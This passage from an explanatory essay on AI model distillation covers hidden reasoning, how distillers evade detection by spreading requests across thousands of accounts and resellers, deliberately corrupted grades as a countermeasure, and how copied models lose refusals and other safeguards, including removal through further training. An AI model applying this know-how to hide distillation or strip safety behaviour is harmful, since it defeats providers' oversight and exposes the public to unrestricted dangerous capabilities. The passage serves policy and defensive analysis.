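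OpenAI also found that, on coding and defensive security tasks, students trained on the larger model's exact reasoning did better than students trained on summaries of it, even after some reinforcement learning. Hiding the exact reasoning therefore makes copying less effective. But developers who test a defence only before reinforcement learning can overestimate it, because the student may learn through that training what it failed to copy. Hiding the reasoning also hurts honest customers because, as O'Shei points out, people use it to notice when an agent is going wrong.

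These defences barely affect grading, because the grader can reason in private and return one number, which is as useful as before. A developer who wants written explanations, for instance to train a smaller grader, can ask for them in the visible answer, though they may be less faithful than the hidden reasoning.

Grading is easiest to detect by its volume. Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive requests in a few areas, and a training run sends the same rubric repeatedly with different attempts. Spreading the requests over many accounts helps to hide them. Anthropic has described a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, which would split a million grades into fewer than 50 per account. Detection then depends on linking the accounts through payments, timing or wording. CNAS notes that cloud companies that resell models often promise not to show customers' requests to the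 model's developer, which makes detection harder. Ordinary companies also use language models to grade their own products, so a rubric in a request isn't suspicious.

The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers, and this could work on grades too. Suppose the provider reverses a random share e of pass-or-fail verdicts on tasks that the student solves half the time. The average difference between the grades of good and bad attempts is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so the student needs about 1 ÷ (1 − 2e)² times as many attempts to learn the same thing. That is about 1.6 times as many if one verdict in ten is reversed, and 2.8 times as many if one in five is. Consistent errors would do more damage, as with the student that stopped naming former capitals. But a developer can test the grader with attempts whose correct grades it already knows, and stop using the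 provider if the verdicts look wrong. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would also get bad grades without knowing why.

### Whether safeguards come with the abilities

Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum warns of the same risk. Some safeguards are separate programs that frontier companies run to screen requests and monitor accounts, and a distilled model cannot acquire these by training on the teacher's text or grades.

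Refusals are different because they are part of the model's behaviour, so a student could learn them, but only if the training data contains them. A developer that wants coding skill collects coding answers and has good reason to discard refusals as failed responses. The student can then gain a dangerous skill without learning to refuse requests to use it.

When a student is trained on grades, how cautious it becomes depends on the rubric. Constitutional AI showed that a model's judgements can make another model less harmful, while NVIDIA's example rewards a student for refusing less. A developer who leaves harm out of the rubric may still pass on a little of the grader's caution if the grader marks down dangerous answers anyway, but this isn't guaranteed.

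Copying therefore tends to lose safeguards, although the developer can rebuild them. Anthropic said more carefully in October that companies had in practice released distilled models without matching safeguards. If the weights are public, even good refusals offer limited protection, because users can remove them with further training. The abilities are already substantial. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.
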